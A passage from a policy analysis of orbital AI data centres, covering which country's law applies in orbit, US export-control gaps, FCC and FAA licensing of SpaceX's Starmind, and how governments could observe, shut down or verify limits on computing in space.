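Astronomers face several kinds of interference. Satellites in constant sunlight reflect light into telescopes, and each data centre would also emit about 100 kilowatts of infrared. The LOFAR radio telescope in Europe has already picked up unintended radio noise from Starlink satellites. NASA warned the FCC that the lasers between Starcloud's satellites could disrupt observations and damage sensitive detectors. The American Astronomical Society was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval of Starmind, which it expects to undermine decades of federal investment in telescopes.

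## Which country's law applies to a computer in orbit

A data centre on the ground is subject to the law of the country it is in, as well as to laws that apply to its operator and its chips wherever they are. A satellite in orbit is not in any country, and it passes over dozens a day. *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), an opinion piece in JURIST by the AI governance advocate Vishal Sharma, warns that orbital servers will become "Legal Ghost Ships" beyond the reach of any audit or subpoena.

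Orbit is no state's territory, as Sharma says, but the space treaties give one state jurisdiction over each registered satellite. For most of the planned data centres, that state would be the United States. The bigger problem is that American law has few rules about what a computer in orbit may do.

### What the treaties settle

More than 110 countries, including every major space power, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II forbids "national appropriation" of outer space (Giannoni-Crystal, 2026, *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*). Brazil can therefore regulate a foreign aircraft in its airspace but not a foreign satellite in orbit above it. In 1976 several equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit over their territory, but other states never accepted the claim.

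Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for what their companies do in space. The "appropriate" state must authorise and continually supervise a company's activities. The treaty does not define "appropriate", but the company's home state is the usual candidate.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state of registry, which is the country that has entered a satellite in its national register, keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a "launching state" can register the satellite. A country qualifies if it launches the satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several countries qualify, they have to agree on which one will register the satellite.

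The state of registry gives the United Nations the satellite's designation, its date and place of launch, its basic orbital parameters and its "general function". It does not have to report what chips are on board or who uses them.

If an American company launches a data-centre satellite from Florida on an American rocket, the United States is the launching state, the state of registry and the state responsible for supervision. An American court can fine the owner, freeze its bank accounts and order its staff to hand over files, even though, as Sharma objects, it cannot seize a server in orbit. The CLOUD Act already covers data that American providers control in other countries, and nothing in its wording suggests an exception for satellites.

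Other countries lose more control when a data centre is in orbit. A satellite is not on any country's territory, so no country has the power that a host has over a data centre on the ground, and the operator's home state becomes more important.

### Flags of convenience

Shipowners often register their vessels in countries they have little connection with, to get lower taxes or lighter rules. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but an international tribunal decided in 1999 that the lack of such a link did not entitle other states to refuse to recognise a ship's registration.

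A country cannot sell satellite registrations so easily, because only a launching state can register a satellite. A company could try to get around this by setting up a subsidiary in a lenient country to order the launch. That country could then claim to have procured the launch, although lawyers disagree about whether a private company's order counts.

Liability makes registering satellites unattractive to a lenient country. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, launching states must pay for damage that a space object causes on the ground even if nobody was at fault. Panama takes on no comparable risk when it registers a ship. A small state that registered 100,000 satellites could face claims for decades, and it would remain a launching state even if the company moved elsewhere.

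American regulators can also pursue American companies that launch abroad. In 2017 the FCC refused to approve four tiny satellites from a Californian start-up, Swarm, because they would be hard to track. Swarm launched them from India anyway, and the FCC fined it $900,000. A foreign subsidiary could get its radio licence from another government, but it would still need the FCC's approval to use ground stations in the United States.

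Some companies do compare governments before choosing one to sponsor their satellites. In 2021 Rwanda applied to the UN's telecommunications agency on behalf of E-Space, a start-up founded by an American entrepreneur, for radio frequencies for more than 300,000 satellites. The application did not put any satellites on Rwanda's register, but it shows that a small country may be willing to sponsor a very large constellation.

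A satellite can also change owners after launch, and the Registration Convention has no procedure for this. When a Dutch company, New Skies, took over satellites already in orbit, the Netherlands told the UN in 2003 that it was not their launching state but did have jurisdiction and control over them. A lenient country could take the same position after buying a data centre already in orbit, and the original launching states would remain liable for damage.

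Flags of convenience are therefore possible, but they will probably be less common than at sea. SpaceX has little to gain from one, because it depends on American launch sites and government contracts. A flag of convenience would suit a smaller company that buys its launches abroad and has few American customers.

### Launching a chip is not exporting it

The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to many countries, but not to send them into orbit. *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists launching a spacecraft or "other item" into space. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing amended other provisions in the same part of the regulations, but BIS could not abolish the exclusion for launches by itself, because Congress put it in a statute, 51 USC 50919(f).

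Ground Based Space Matters' *ITAR and the FAA's Exclusive Licensing Jurisdiction*, a post on a space-law blog, traces the statute to 1984. The first commercial rocket companies had needed permission under arms-export rules that Congress had not designed for them. A House committee found that this caused confusion and did not deal properly with technical safety, so Congress moved launches to a separate licensing system. Congress was thinking of rockets and communications satellites rather than computing power that someone in another country could rent.

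Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export* (2016), a person in the United States can export a spacecraft, even one already in orbit, by transferring its registration, control or ownership. For an ordinary spacecraft, the transfer counts as an export only if the recipient is in, or a national of, a D:5 country such as China. For spacecraft that service or assemble others, it counts if the recipient is from any foreign country.

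| Transaction | Is it an export under US law? |
|---|---|
| Launching AI chips from Texas | No |
| Shipping a satellite to New Zealand for launch | Yes |
| Selling an orbital data centre to a Japanese company | Not under the clause on spacecraft transfers |
| Selling it to a company in China | Yes |
| Selling a repair satellite to a Japanese company | Yes |

A satellite shipped to New Zealand may need an export licence, depending on how BIS classifies it and who owns it. Since 2013, Congress has also barred American satellites from being launched in China unless the president grants a waiver.

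The clause on spacecraft transfers seems weaker than the rules for chips on the ground. For chips, BIS looks at where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, while the spacecraft clause refers to a person "in or a national of" a D:5 country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia might fall outside that wording, although the clause might still cover a sale that gave the Chinese parent actual control.

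The launch exemption does not help China's orbital projects get American chips. A Chinese company has to bring a chip to its satellite factory before launching it, and US export controls already cover that shipment. The exemption mainly benefits companies that can lawfully put chips on a satellite in the United States.

### Renting an American satellite to a Chinese company

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 control on rented computing, section 744.24, applies to data centres "wherever located". That could include data centres in orbit, but the section requires a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

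Suppose SpaceX imports chips from Taiwan, builds them into satellites in Texas, launches them from there and rents them to a company in Beijing. Bringing the chips into the United States is not an export, and neither is the launch. The rental is not an in-country transfer, because that has to take place within a foreign country and the satellites are in orbit. Running programs on a spacecraft also does not obviously give the tenant "control" of it, because the owner still steers it and can end the lease.

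On this reading, the rental would not need a licence under section 744.24. This is an inference from the wording, and BIS might disagree. The introduction to the rule also requires a licence when an "overseas data center" later starts serving Chinese customers, and BIS could argue that a satellite is overseas because it is outside the United States. The operator would reply that the licence requirement still depends on a transfer, and that the United States has jurisdiction over the satellite anyway.

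The result changes if the company launches from New Zealand. Shipping the satellite there is an export, and the words "wherever located" could bring that export under the rule if the exporter knows that Chinese tenants will use the satellite. The same would be true of chips shipped from Taiwan to a Japanese satellite maker. Two identical satellites could therefore have different legal positions because their owners launched them from different places.

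The amounts involved would easily be large enough to matter. If each of SpaceX's AI1 satellites carried 72 chips as fast as NVIDIA's B200, five of them would exceed the rule's limit of 12 million TPP:

5 × 72 × 36,000 ≈ 13 million

An American satellite would in effect be exempt, as data centres inside the United States are. The Remote Access Security Act could close both gaps because it would regulate access rather than shipments. It would not need to treat the launch as an export, so it should not conflict with the 1984 principle.

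### What the FCC approved

Under the FCC's order approving Starmind, SpaceX loses the permission if it doesn't use it by set deadlines. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* reports that these deadlines all fall on 25 November, the anniversary of the order.

| Year | Satellites required | Average added per year since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | – |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
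| 2038 | 500,000 | about 133,000 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

The first deadline is easy to meet, but the last is extremely demanding. If each satellite weighs two tonnes and each rocket carries 150 tonnes, adding 250,000 satellites a year would take over 3,300 launches a year, or about nine a day, not counting replacements for worn-out satellites. SpaceX's Starship sites currently have approval for 145 launches a year. The deadlines are poor evidence of how many satellites SpaceX will build, because the FCC sets them mainly to stop companies from reserving radio frequencies they do not use.

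According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX may use the assigned radio frequencies only for backup and emergency control of the satellites. The FCC does not license the lasers that will carry normal traffic. The 15-year licence starts once the first satellite is working. The FCC put off a decision on SpaceX's request to dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere.

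The FCC found that Starmind served the public interest and met its rules on orbital debris. ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) reported that the agency set aside objections about matters it had no authority over, such as the environment. The FCC also said that effects on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction.

The FCC had explained this narrow view of its powers four months earlier, when it approved a satellite that would reflect sunlight onto the ground at night. More than 1,800 people had written to the FCC, many of them worried about the mirror. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) replied that the agency's authority covers radio and orbital debris and does not automatically extend to everything else a spacecraft does. The order cited a 2005 case in which a court ruled that the FCC could not regulate the internal design of television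 sets merely because they receive broadcasts.

The same reasoning would probably stop the FCC from setting conditions on AI training in orbit, because a satellite's AI chips have even less to do with its backup radio than the inside of a television has to do with broadcasting. But the mirror decision concerned one test satellite, and the FCC limited its finding to "this instance", so the question is not fully settled.

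Even the debris rules fit a large constellation badly. The FCC treats a satellite that can steer effectively as having no risk of hitting large objects, and limits the chance that falling debris will injure or kill someone to 1 in 10,000 per spacecraft. It does not add these risks up. If a million satellites each just met the limit, the expected number of casualties would be:

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100

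Most satellites should be well below this total, since their makers design them to burn up almost completely, but the rule as written would allow it.

### Who examines what the computer does

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses American launches and reviews what the rockets carry. eCFR's *Payload review and determination* requires that a launch not endanger public health, safety or property, or jeopardise national security, foreign policy or the country's international obligations. The FAA consults the Defense and State departments, and applicants must disclose the satellite's function, intended operations, use of encryption and any foreign ownership.

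The listed questions don't cover which AI models will run on board, who will rent the computing or how much of it they will use. The FAA can demand any other information it needs to apply the test, so officials worried about military use could ask. But the review happens before launch. An operator can upload a new model or accept a new tenant the following week, and the FAA does not routinely check what customers run on a satellite.

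A third licence, from the Commerce Department, applies only to satellites that observe the Earth. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) includes orbital computing among new activities that "fall outside of the existing legislative authorities". The United States has promised under Article VI to supervise its companies' activities in space continuously, but no agency has a clear duty to supervise orbital computing.

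The department proposes a voluntary certificate for companies. Officials would circulate each application to other agencies and normally decide within 120 days. The FCC and the FAA could then accept the certificate in place of parts of their own reviews, which gives companies a reason to apply. In November 2026 the Office of Space Commerce chose four companies for a trial and published a draft application form, according to its *Space Commerce Certification*.

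The proposed scheme could become the first American review to examine orbital computing itself. It names orbital data centres as an activity that may need specific commitments, and its criteria include national security. However, a company that expects awkward questions can use the existing licences instead of applying. The office also bases the scheme legally on its duty to promote the space industry, which is an odd basis for supervising it.

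Other reviews are getting narrower. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FAA proposed to stop applying requirements of 13 environmental and natural-resource laws to commercial launch licences. The law firm asks whether permission for one part of a mission amounts to government review of the whole. Under present rules, it does not for Starmind. The FCC has reviewed Starmind's radios and debris plans, and the FAA will consider whether the satellites are safe to launch.

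AI laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act still apply to a developer that trains in orbit. The developer might more easily avoid laws that depend on where an act happens. In 1990 Congress extended patent law to inventions used on spacecraft under US jurisdiction, but it has passed no equivalent for copyright. A developer could argue that copying books onto a satellite's chips does not take place in the United States. But it would probably have copied the books on the ground before uploading them, which weakens the argument.

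### Data protection and localisation

Many privacy laws apply in orbit because they protect particular people wherever their data is held. New York requires companies to report breaches of its residents' private information, and this would include breaches on a satellite. The GDPR applies to companies with an establishment in the EU, and to many outside companies that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Giannoni-Crystal thinks it would arguably also apply to a satellite on an EU country's register. The 1998 agreement on the International Space Station is a useful precedent because each partner keeps jurisdiction over its own modules.

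Enforcement is harder. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend its service. The app disappeared from app stores, but the website remained available because DeepSeek had no presence in the EU and did not cooperate. An orbital operator with no European office could also refuse to cooperate. But most operators will have customers, ground stations or bank accounts in Europe, which regulators can use as leverage. This would work much better on SpaceX than on a company that serves only its home market.

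Data-localisation laws cause a more basic problem. Russia, for example, requires companies to keep its citizens' personal data in databases on Russian territory. A satellite is outside that territory even when it flies over Moscow, and even if Russia registered it. A government could amend its law to count satellites on its own register as domestic, but that would help only countries that have such satellites. For other countries, data stored in orbit would still be stored abroad.

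American companies have a similar worry about controlled technical data. Export law covers a "transmission out of the United States", and sending engineering files to a satellite looks like one. The launch exemption covers the satellite but not files sent to it later. A separate exemption covers data that stay encrypted from sender to recipient, but a computer usually has to decrypt data to work on them, so this exemption suits backup storage better than AI.

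### The digital flag state

Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026) proposes to settle these questions by treating a satellite like a ship. Its author, Joseph Yaffe, is the chief operating officer of Aetherflux, a space company that would benefit from the change. He worries that a bank will not use an orbital data centre if its lawyers cannot rule out that data count as a foreign export whenever the satellite crosses a border.

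Under his proposal, the United States would treat an American satellite as American soil for privacy and export law. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data go up or come down, and flying over a country would have no legal effect. To qualify, an operator would have to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware and that foreign actors had no electronic access to it.

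Article II largely resolves the worry about flying over other countries, since no state has sovereignty over the orbit above it. The proposal would be more useful for the uplink problem. The 1990 patent law shows that Congress can treat activity on a satellite as domestic, and a similar law for technical data would make the rules clear for an American bank or defence company.

Yaffe's proposal would do less for a commercial cloud with customers around the world. Renting computing to a French company gives a foreign actor electronic access, so on a strict reading the satellite would lose its protection. The United States also cannot exempt a satellite from the GDPR by declaring it American soil, because the EU's claim rests on the people whose data are involved. Other governments would have to agree to give up their claims over data between uplink and downlink, and Yaffe offers them little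 in return.

Treating American satellites as American soil could weaken chip controls. Leasing one to a company in Beijing would then clearly resemble leasing a data centre in Texas, and BIS could no longer argue that the satellite was an overseas data centre. To prevent this, Congress would need to pass a control on remote access first or exclude chip rentals from the new status.

The shipping comparison is also flawed because satellites never enter a port. Countries that distrust a flag of convenience can inspect a ship when it enters their ports and detain it if it is unsafe. The nearest equivalent for a satellite is a ground station, where a government can block traffic but cannot inspect the computer. If registration alone decided which data laws applied, companies would have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient registry.

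## How orbit would change inspection, shutdown and supply

A government can control a data centre on the ground by watching it, entering it, cutting its power or refusing it new chips. Putting the same chips on satellites makes some of these measures easier and others nearly impossible. The comparison below assumes that orbital data centres can be made to work, since governments have little to control in orbit today beyond a few test satellites.

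### What outsiders can see

Nobody can hide a large satellite in low orbit for long. Several countries track objects much smaller than a data centre, and operators publish positions to avoid collisions. SpaceX, the company with the largest plans, says that about once an hour it shares precise predictions of where its satellites will be, according to its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to critics of its FCC application.

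Outsiders with a good photograph of a satellite could also measure its solar panels and calculate a rough upper limit on its power. By Forethought's figures, the next generation of Starlink satellites gets 50.4 kilowatts from 257 square metres of panels, or 196 watts per square metre. At that rate, SpaceX's AI1 would need about 765 square metres to reach its peak of 150 kilowatts. The upper limit would have to allow for better solar cells.

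Heat could show how much of that power the satellite is using. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres on Earth. The measurement might be cleaner in orbit, where heat can leave only as radiation. In Forethought's model, a radiator at 40°C sheds 866 watts per square metre more than it absorbs. If the satellite halved its computing, the radiator would cool to about −1°C. An infrared telescope could in principle distinguish a busy satellite from an idle one, though an operator could mislead it by running heaters or closing off part of the radiator.

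None of this shows what the chips are computing. Ansari cites programs that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but they relied on readings from inside the cluster, such as network traffic and the load on each chip. SpaceX has those readings for its own satellites and has no duty to publish them. Its FCC licence requires it to report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed, how many communicated with Earth and how many it has removed, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

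The satellites' formation may be a better clue to whether they are training a large model. Training one takes very fast links, which is why Google wants its satellites only 100–200 metres apart. Inference doesn't need such a tight formation, and tracking stations would notice hundreds of satellites flying in one. A tight formation would be a good reason to ask questions, but its absence would not rule out training by slower methods that need less communication.

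### Inspection before and after launch

A commentary in the National Law Review argues that all major AI governance frameworks assume someone can audit the system, and that this assumption fails in orbit. Sharma reports in JURIST that several unnamed regulators privately admit they have no way to inspect or seize a computer once it leaves the atmosphere. Courts can still reach the operator and its records on the ground, but officials can't visit the machines to check that the records are accurate.

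Inspectors can examine satellites before launch. Every satellite passes through a factory and a launch site, where they could count the chips, record the key that identifies each one and seal the case. The operator of a data centre on the ground can add chips the day after an inspection, but a satellite built without docking ports keeps the hardware it was launched with, so a single inspection sets a lasting limit on its computing power.

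Sealed hardware might also be more trustworthy in orbit. On Earth, a chip's owner can open it and try to extract its key or disable its meter, but after launch the owner can't reach it. An owner who wanted to cheat would have to tamper with the chip before launch or find a flaw in its software, so inspectors would need to guard each satellite from inspection until lift-off.

Breakdowns would be harder to handle in orbit, because an inspector could not tell a broken meter from one that had been deliberately disabled. The United States, Russia and China are developing spacecraft that can approach other satellites, but these could only photograph the outside, and the owner might mistake the approach for an attack. The simplest solution would be to require each chip to stop working when its meter does, although the operator would then lose the use of some good chips because of faulty meters.

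Large constellations make sampling difficult. Suppose that a satellite carries 72 chips as fast as NVIDIA's B200, that they run at 40% of their peak speed, and that a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (72 × 9 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000 seconds) ≈ 200 satellites

With fast enough links, 200 satellites could complete a training run at the threshold in California's law. If SpaceX had a million satellites and 200 of them had disabled meters, inspectors would have to check about 15,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 200. They would do better to examine satellites that are due to fly close together.

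### Stopping the computing

Police can enter a data centre on the ground, and the grid operator can cut its power. Both measures mainly affect the owner and its customers. Police can't reach a satellite, and it makes its own electricity, so a government would have to get the satellite's operator to shut it down, block its communication links or use a weapon.

| Measure | Who can use it | Cost to third parties |
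|---|---|---|
| Entering a building or cutting its power | The host state | Other tenants lose service |
| Ordering the operator to switch off the chips | A state with power over the operator | Customers lose service |
| Blocking ground stations | Each state on its own territory | Others on the same network may lose service |
| Jamming radio links | Any state with equipment in range | Nearby users of the same frequencies lose service |
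| Destroying satellites with missiles | The few states that have such weapons | Debris endangers other satellites, possibly for decades |
| Nuclear explosion in orbit | A nuclear power with suitable rockets | Satellites of every country may fail |

Switching off the chips by command is the cheapest and safest measure. If the operator refuses, its government can seize the control centre on the ground. However, the command may not arrive immediately. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026), a proposal for checking AI decisions on small satellites, assumes a satellite works on its own for 86 minutes of each orbit. SpaceX's satellites should be in contact nearly all the time because they will send their traffic through Starlink.

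A government with no power over the operator could try to block its ground stations. This would stop an inference service, because customers couldn't receive the answers. It would be less effective against training, since the satellites could finish the run without contact and send down the result later. The weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up 671 gigabytes, which a laser link running at 200 gigabits a second could deliver to a single ground station in a friendly country in 27 seconds.

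Cutting the links completely would also be dangerous, because satellites need current information about other objects to avoid collisions. A safe off switch would stop the AI chips but leave the steering and communications running. Engineers would have to build such a switch into the satellite before launch.

Jamming has had mixed results. Russia tried to jam Starlink in Ukraine in 2022, but SpaceX largely defeated the attempt with software updates. In 2026 Iran blocked more than 80% of the data on some links. According to Forethought, SpaceX reduced the loss to about 10% in some areas but did not fully restore service.

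Missiles are a poor way to stop a constellation. Forethought estimates that a missile costs tens of millions of dollars, while a satellite costs a few million. At $20 million a missile, destroying the 200 satellites in the example above would cost $4 billion, and the operator could launch replacements in batches. The debris would also threaten the attacker's own satellites, though this is less of a deterrent to a country that has few. NSDPI points out that one large station would be much more vulnerable, because a single strike could disable it. Starcloud's planned stations would therefore be easier to stop by force than SpaceX's Starmind.

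The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is most concerned about this kind of attack. Debris could damage weather, navigation and communications satellites that had no part in the conflict, and the victim might see the attack as the start of a wider campaign. The institute wants governments to settle the wartime legal status of orbital data centres before companies deploy them, and to give civilian ones more protection than those that support targeting and command. It also calls for stronger liability for debris, mandatory cyber resilience and crisis hotlines between states, cloud providers and satellite operators.

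The hotlines would be useful whatever the legal rules. The distinction between civilian and military satellites is harder to apply, because an operator can switch a satellite from answering shoppers' questions to analysing radar images within minutes. SpaceX also has large military contracts, so an enemy may not believe that Starmind is purely civilian. In May 2026 the US Space Force awarded SpaceX nearly $4.2 billion for satellites that track aircraft, two days after a $2.3 billion contract for a military data network (Wolfe, 2026, *SpaceX Gets Nearly $4.2 Billion Nod From Space Force For Initial SB-AMTI*).

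### Stolen chips and rented access

Smuggling would be much less of a problem in orbit, because nobody can remove chips from a satellite and take them across a border, and tracking stations can locate the satellite. The risk would shift to the period before launch. A dishonest company could buy chips for its satellites, sell them in China and launch dummies, and no auditor could visit the satellites to check. Requiring regular signed messages from the chips would expose the fraud, so attestation would matter even more for satellites than for data centres on the ground.

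Model weights would be safer as well. Forethought concludes that orbit almost eliminates theft by people with physical access, one of the hardest threats to prevent in a building. An operator could launch the satellites without the weights, then upload them over an encrypted link. Hackers could still attack the control centre. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems across Europe by breaking into the ground network of the satellite company Viasat.

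Operators can sell access to chips in orbit as easily as to chips on the ground, and the American rule on rented computing may not apply to a satellite launched from the United States. If more computing moves into orbit, chip controls will depend less on customs officers and more on how carefully a few operators check their customers.

### From local permits to launch licences

An operator that puts a data centre in orbit avoids the local permits and waits for grid connections that delay data centres on Earth, and no host government can threaten to close the site. Malaysia, for example, could still tax a local company that rents satellites, but it could no longer control the data centre through access to land, water and electricity.

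Moving computing to orbit would give more power to the national government that licenses launches. Forethought estimates that SpaceX could add only about half a gigawatt of orbital computing a year under the current limit of 145 annual Starship flights. The FAA could hold back the whole industry by leaving that limit in place. Stopping launches would also shrink an existing fleet, by a fifth of its original size each year if satellites last five years and the operator launched them at a steady rate. But this is far too slow for an emergency, and two executive orders in 2025 told agencies to approve launches faster.

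Radio licences give governments less control than they seem to, because SpaceX's satellites will carry their ordinary traffic by laser and use their assigned frequencies only as a backup. CircleID reports that the company must stop any transmission that causes harmful interference. But if the FCC withdrew the frequencies altogether, the satellites would lose their emergency controls but still carry their ordinary traffic.

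Traffic from a data centre in orbit still has to reach the ground. Starlink sends it down by radio, and each country decides which transmitters it allows on its territory. A government can therefore refuse to license ground stations or customers' dishes, which gives it some of the control it would have over a local data centre. Enforcement is imperfect, as smuggled Starlink dishes in Iran have shown.

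### SpaceX's position

These controls would mostly apply to one company. SpaceX made 161 of the 195 FAA-licensed launches in the 2025 financial year, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX的另一面* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's power. It has carried over 80% of the mass launched worldwide each year since 2023, according to the text of its share prospectus on ChainCatcher. Starship, which reached orbit and released satellites for the first time in September 2026, could extend this lead. Forethought estimates that the closest competitors are three to five years behind.

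SpaceX also owns the AI developer xAI and already rents data centres on Earth to xAI's rivals Google and Anthropic (Lange, 2026, *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*). If orbit became the cheapest place for computing, those companies might need SpaceX's rockets, satellites and Starlink connections as well. SpaceX could then charge them more, delay their launches or reserve the best capacity for its own models.

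Competing satellite companies are already in a similar position. *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, reports that Starlink's main rivals, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, both rely on SpaceX launches. These launches show that SpaceX will serve competitors when it suits its business. Blue Origin, which belongs to Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, has its own rocket, New Glenn, but it carries 45 tonnes to low orbit, compared with 150 to 200 for Starship. Blue Origin has also shelved its work on reusing the upper stage.

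SpaceX denies that it would shut others out. It told the FCC that its million satellites would occupy 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, leaving room for several systems of the same size. The calculation counts only a narrow tube around each orbit. It also doesn't address the main concern about competition, which is that rivals may lack an affordable way to reach orbit even if there is plenty of room for them.

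Tokos thinks the plans could do harm even if they fail. She argues that an "illusion of a solution" can raise SpaceX's share price and strengthen its position while regulators neglect problems on Earth. She wants American agencies to form a joint task force to examine competition, environmental effects and whether the technology works. Her doubts about cooling are less persuasive. She cites an estimate that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators, about 0.2 square kilometres. Based on the radiator sizes estimated in the engineering studies, that area would cool roughly 80 to 170 megawatts, so it is large but not absurd.

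*In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026), an article for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, is more concerned with who controls the data. LaRivee and Petit warn that private contracts may decide who can access it. They are also concerned that Gulf state funds bought an estimated $15 billion to $17 billion of SpaceX's shares when it went public. They propose closer review of foreign investment in space companies and a law to protect American data held outside US jurisdiction. The investors' direct influence is probably small, though, because Elon Musk holds 82.3% of the votes. LaRivee and Petit's other proposal, to review whether SpaceX has become a "defense-critical monopoly", addresses the larger risk.

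Because there are so few operators, the US government can supervise most orbital computing by supervising one American company, SpaceX. But it also depends on SpaceX. In 2025 the company flew 11 of the 12 larger national security missions and all five American missions to the International Space Station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). During a quarrel with President Trump that June, Musk threatened to retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. A regulator that wanted to ground SpaceX's rockets over a dispute about AI would have to consider who else could launch the country's spy satellites.

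The government has tried to reduce this dependence. In August 2026 the Space Force divided contracts for its data network among five manufacturers (Holmes, 2026, *Space Force Awards Space Data Network Contracts to Five Satellite Manufacturers*). The contracts give the government more choice of satellites but not of cheap rockets.

### A separate Chinese system

American launch and radio licences would have no effect on a Chinese constellation with its own rockets, chips and ground stations. As NSDPI notes, China has built up ground stations and partnerships in Africa, South America and elsewhere. It could offer orbital computing to countries that can't get American chips or don't want to depend on SpaceX.

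China's rockets are its most obvious weakness. The Long March 9, designed to carry 150 tonnes, is unlikely to fly before 2030. A Chinese company has recovered the first stage of its Zhuque-3 rocket, but 虎嗅网 cautions that one recovery is a long way from routine reuse. It also urges China to support several launch companies so that the country doesn't become as dependent on one as the United States has.

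A shortage of chips may hold China back for longer. Every Huawei chip on a satellite is one fewer for China's data centres on the ground, and a less efficient chip needs more solar panels and radiators to do the same work. American controls on chipmaking equipment would therefore limit a Chinese constellation just as they limit data centres in China. If China overcame the shortage, the United States would have few peaceful ways to restrict its orbital computing other than an agreement.

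Countries with neither rockets nor advanced chips would have to choose between the two systems. An essay in The Space Review warns of profound consequences for global equity if AI infrastructure moves into orbit. A country such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates can bargain with land and electricity when data centres are on the ground, but would have only its market and ground stations to offer if they were in orbit.

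### Verifying a limit on training runs

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations without each other's consent. Each could count the other's satellites, estimate their power and watch for tight formations without any help. These observations would be enough to show that China's present 12 satellites could not break the limit in a reasonable time, but not that a constellation of thousands was complying, because the same satellites can be used for lawful inference and a forbidden training run.

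The two governments could instead limit the total power of computing satellites, which they could check from the satellites' solar panels. The 200 satellites in the earlier example would use about 24 megawatts, so a cap of 10 megawatts per country would stretch the 90-day run to about seven months. But the cap would also prevent almost all the commercial inference that companies want to run in orbit, and the governments would have to lower it as chips became more efficient.

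An agreement that limited only training would need meters inside the chips to count operations and report them to the other side. Ansari finds that the tools most needed to verify treaties, including these meters and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained, are the least mature. The agreement would also have to cover data centres on the ground, or developers would train there instead.

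Several terms would have to be in place before the satellites flew:

- Each side could inspect the other's satellites at the factory and guard them until launch.
- Every AI chip would carry a meter that both sides trusted and would stop if the meter failed.
- Each side could receive the meters' signed reports at its own ground stations, so that the operator could not withhold them.
- Operators could switch off the chips without losing control of the satellite.
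- Both sides would declare planned formations and agree on how closely an inspection spacecraft could approach.

Factory inspections have a precedent in a 1987 missile treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gates of each other's missile plants. Computing satellites would be harder to inspect, because they may carry military equipment or commercial secrets, and because inspectors would have to examine chips rather than count missiles. Either government might also refuse to slow its own programme. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, presented the approval of Starmind as a way for America to lead the world into "the era of super intelligence".

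Nobody appears to have published a complete scheme for verifying limits on orbital computing. The articles from Brookings, the Lowy Institute and the Atlantic Council deal mainly with competition, war and data. *Glass Box at Orbit* reviews several projects, including Starcloud's, and finds that none sets out how to govern its AI's decisions while the system is running.

The first satellites will almost certainly fly without meters, and nobody will be able to add them later. SpaceX plans to start production in late 2027, but even if chip companies began work on suitable meters now, they would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. Governments could still require meters on most of the planned constellation if they made them a condition of launch by the early 2030s, because the early satellites should last only about five years and SpaceX's deadline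 for its first 100,000 is not until November 2035.
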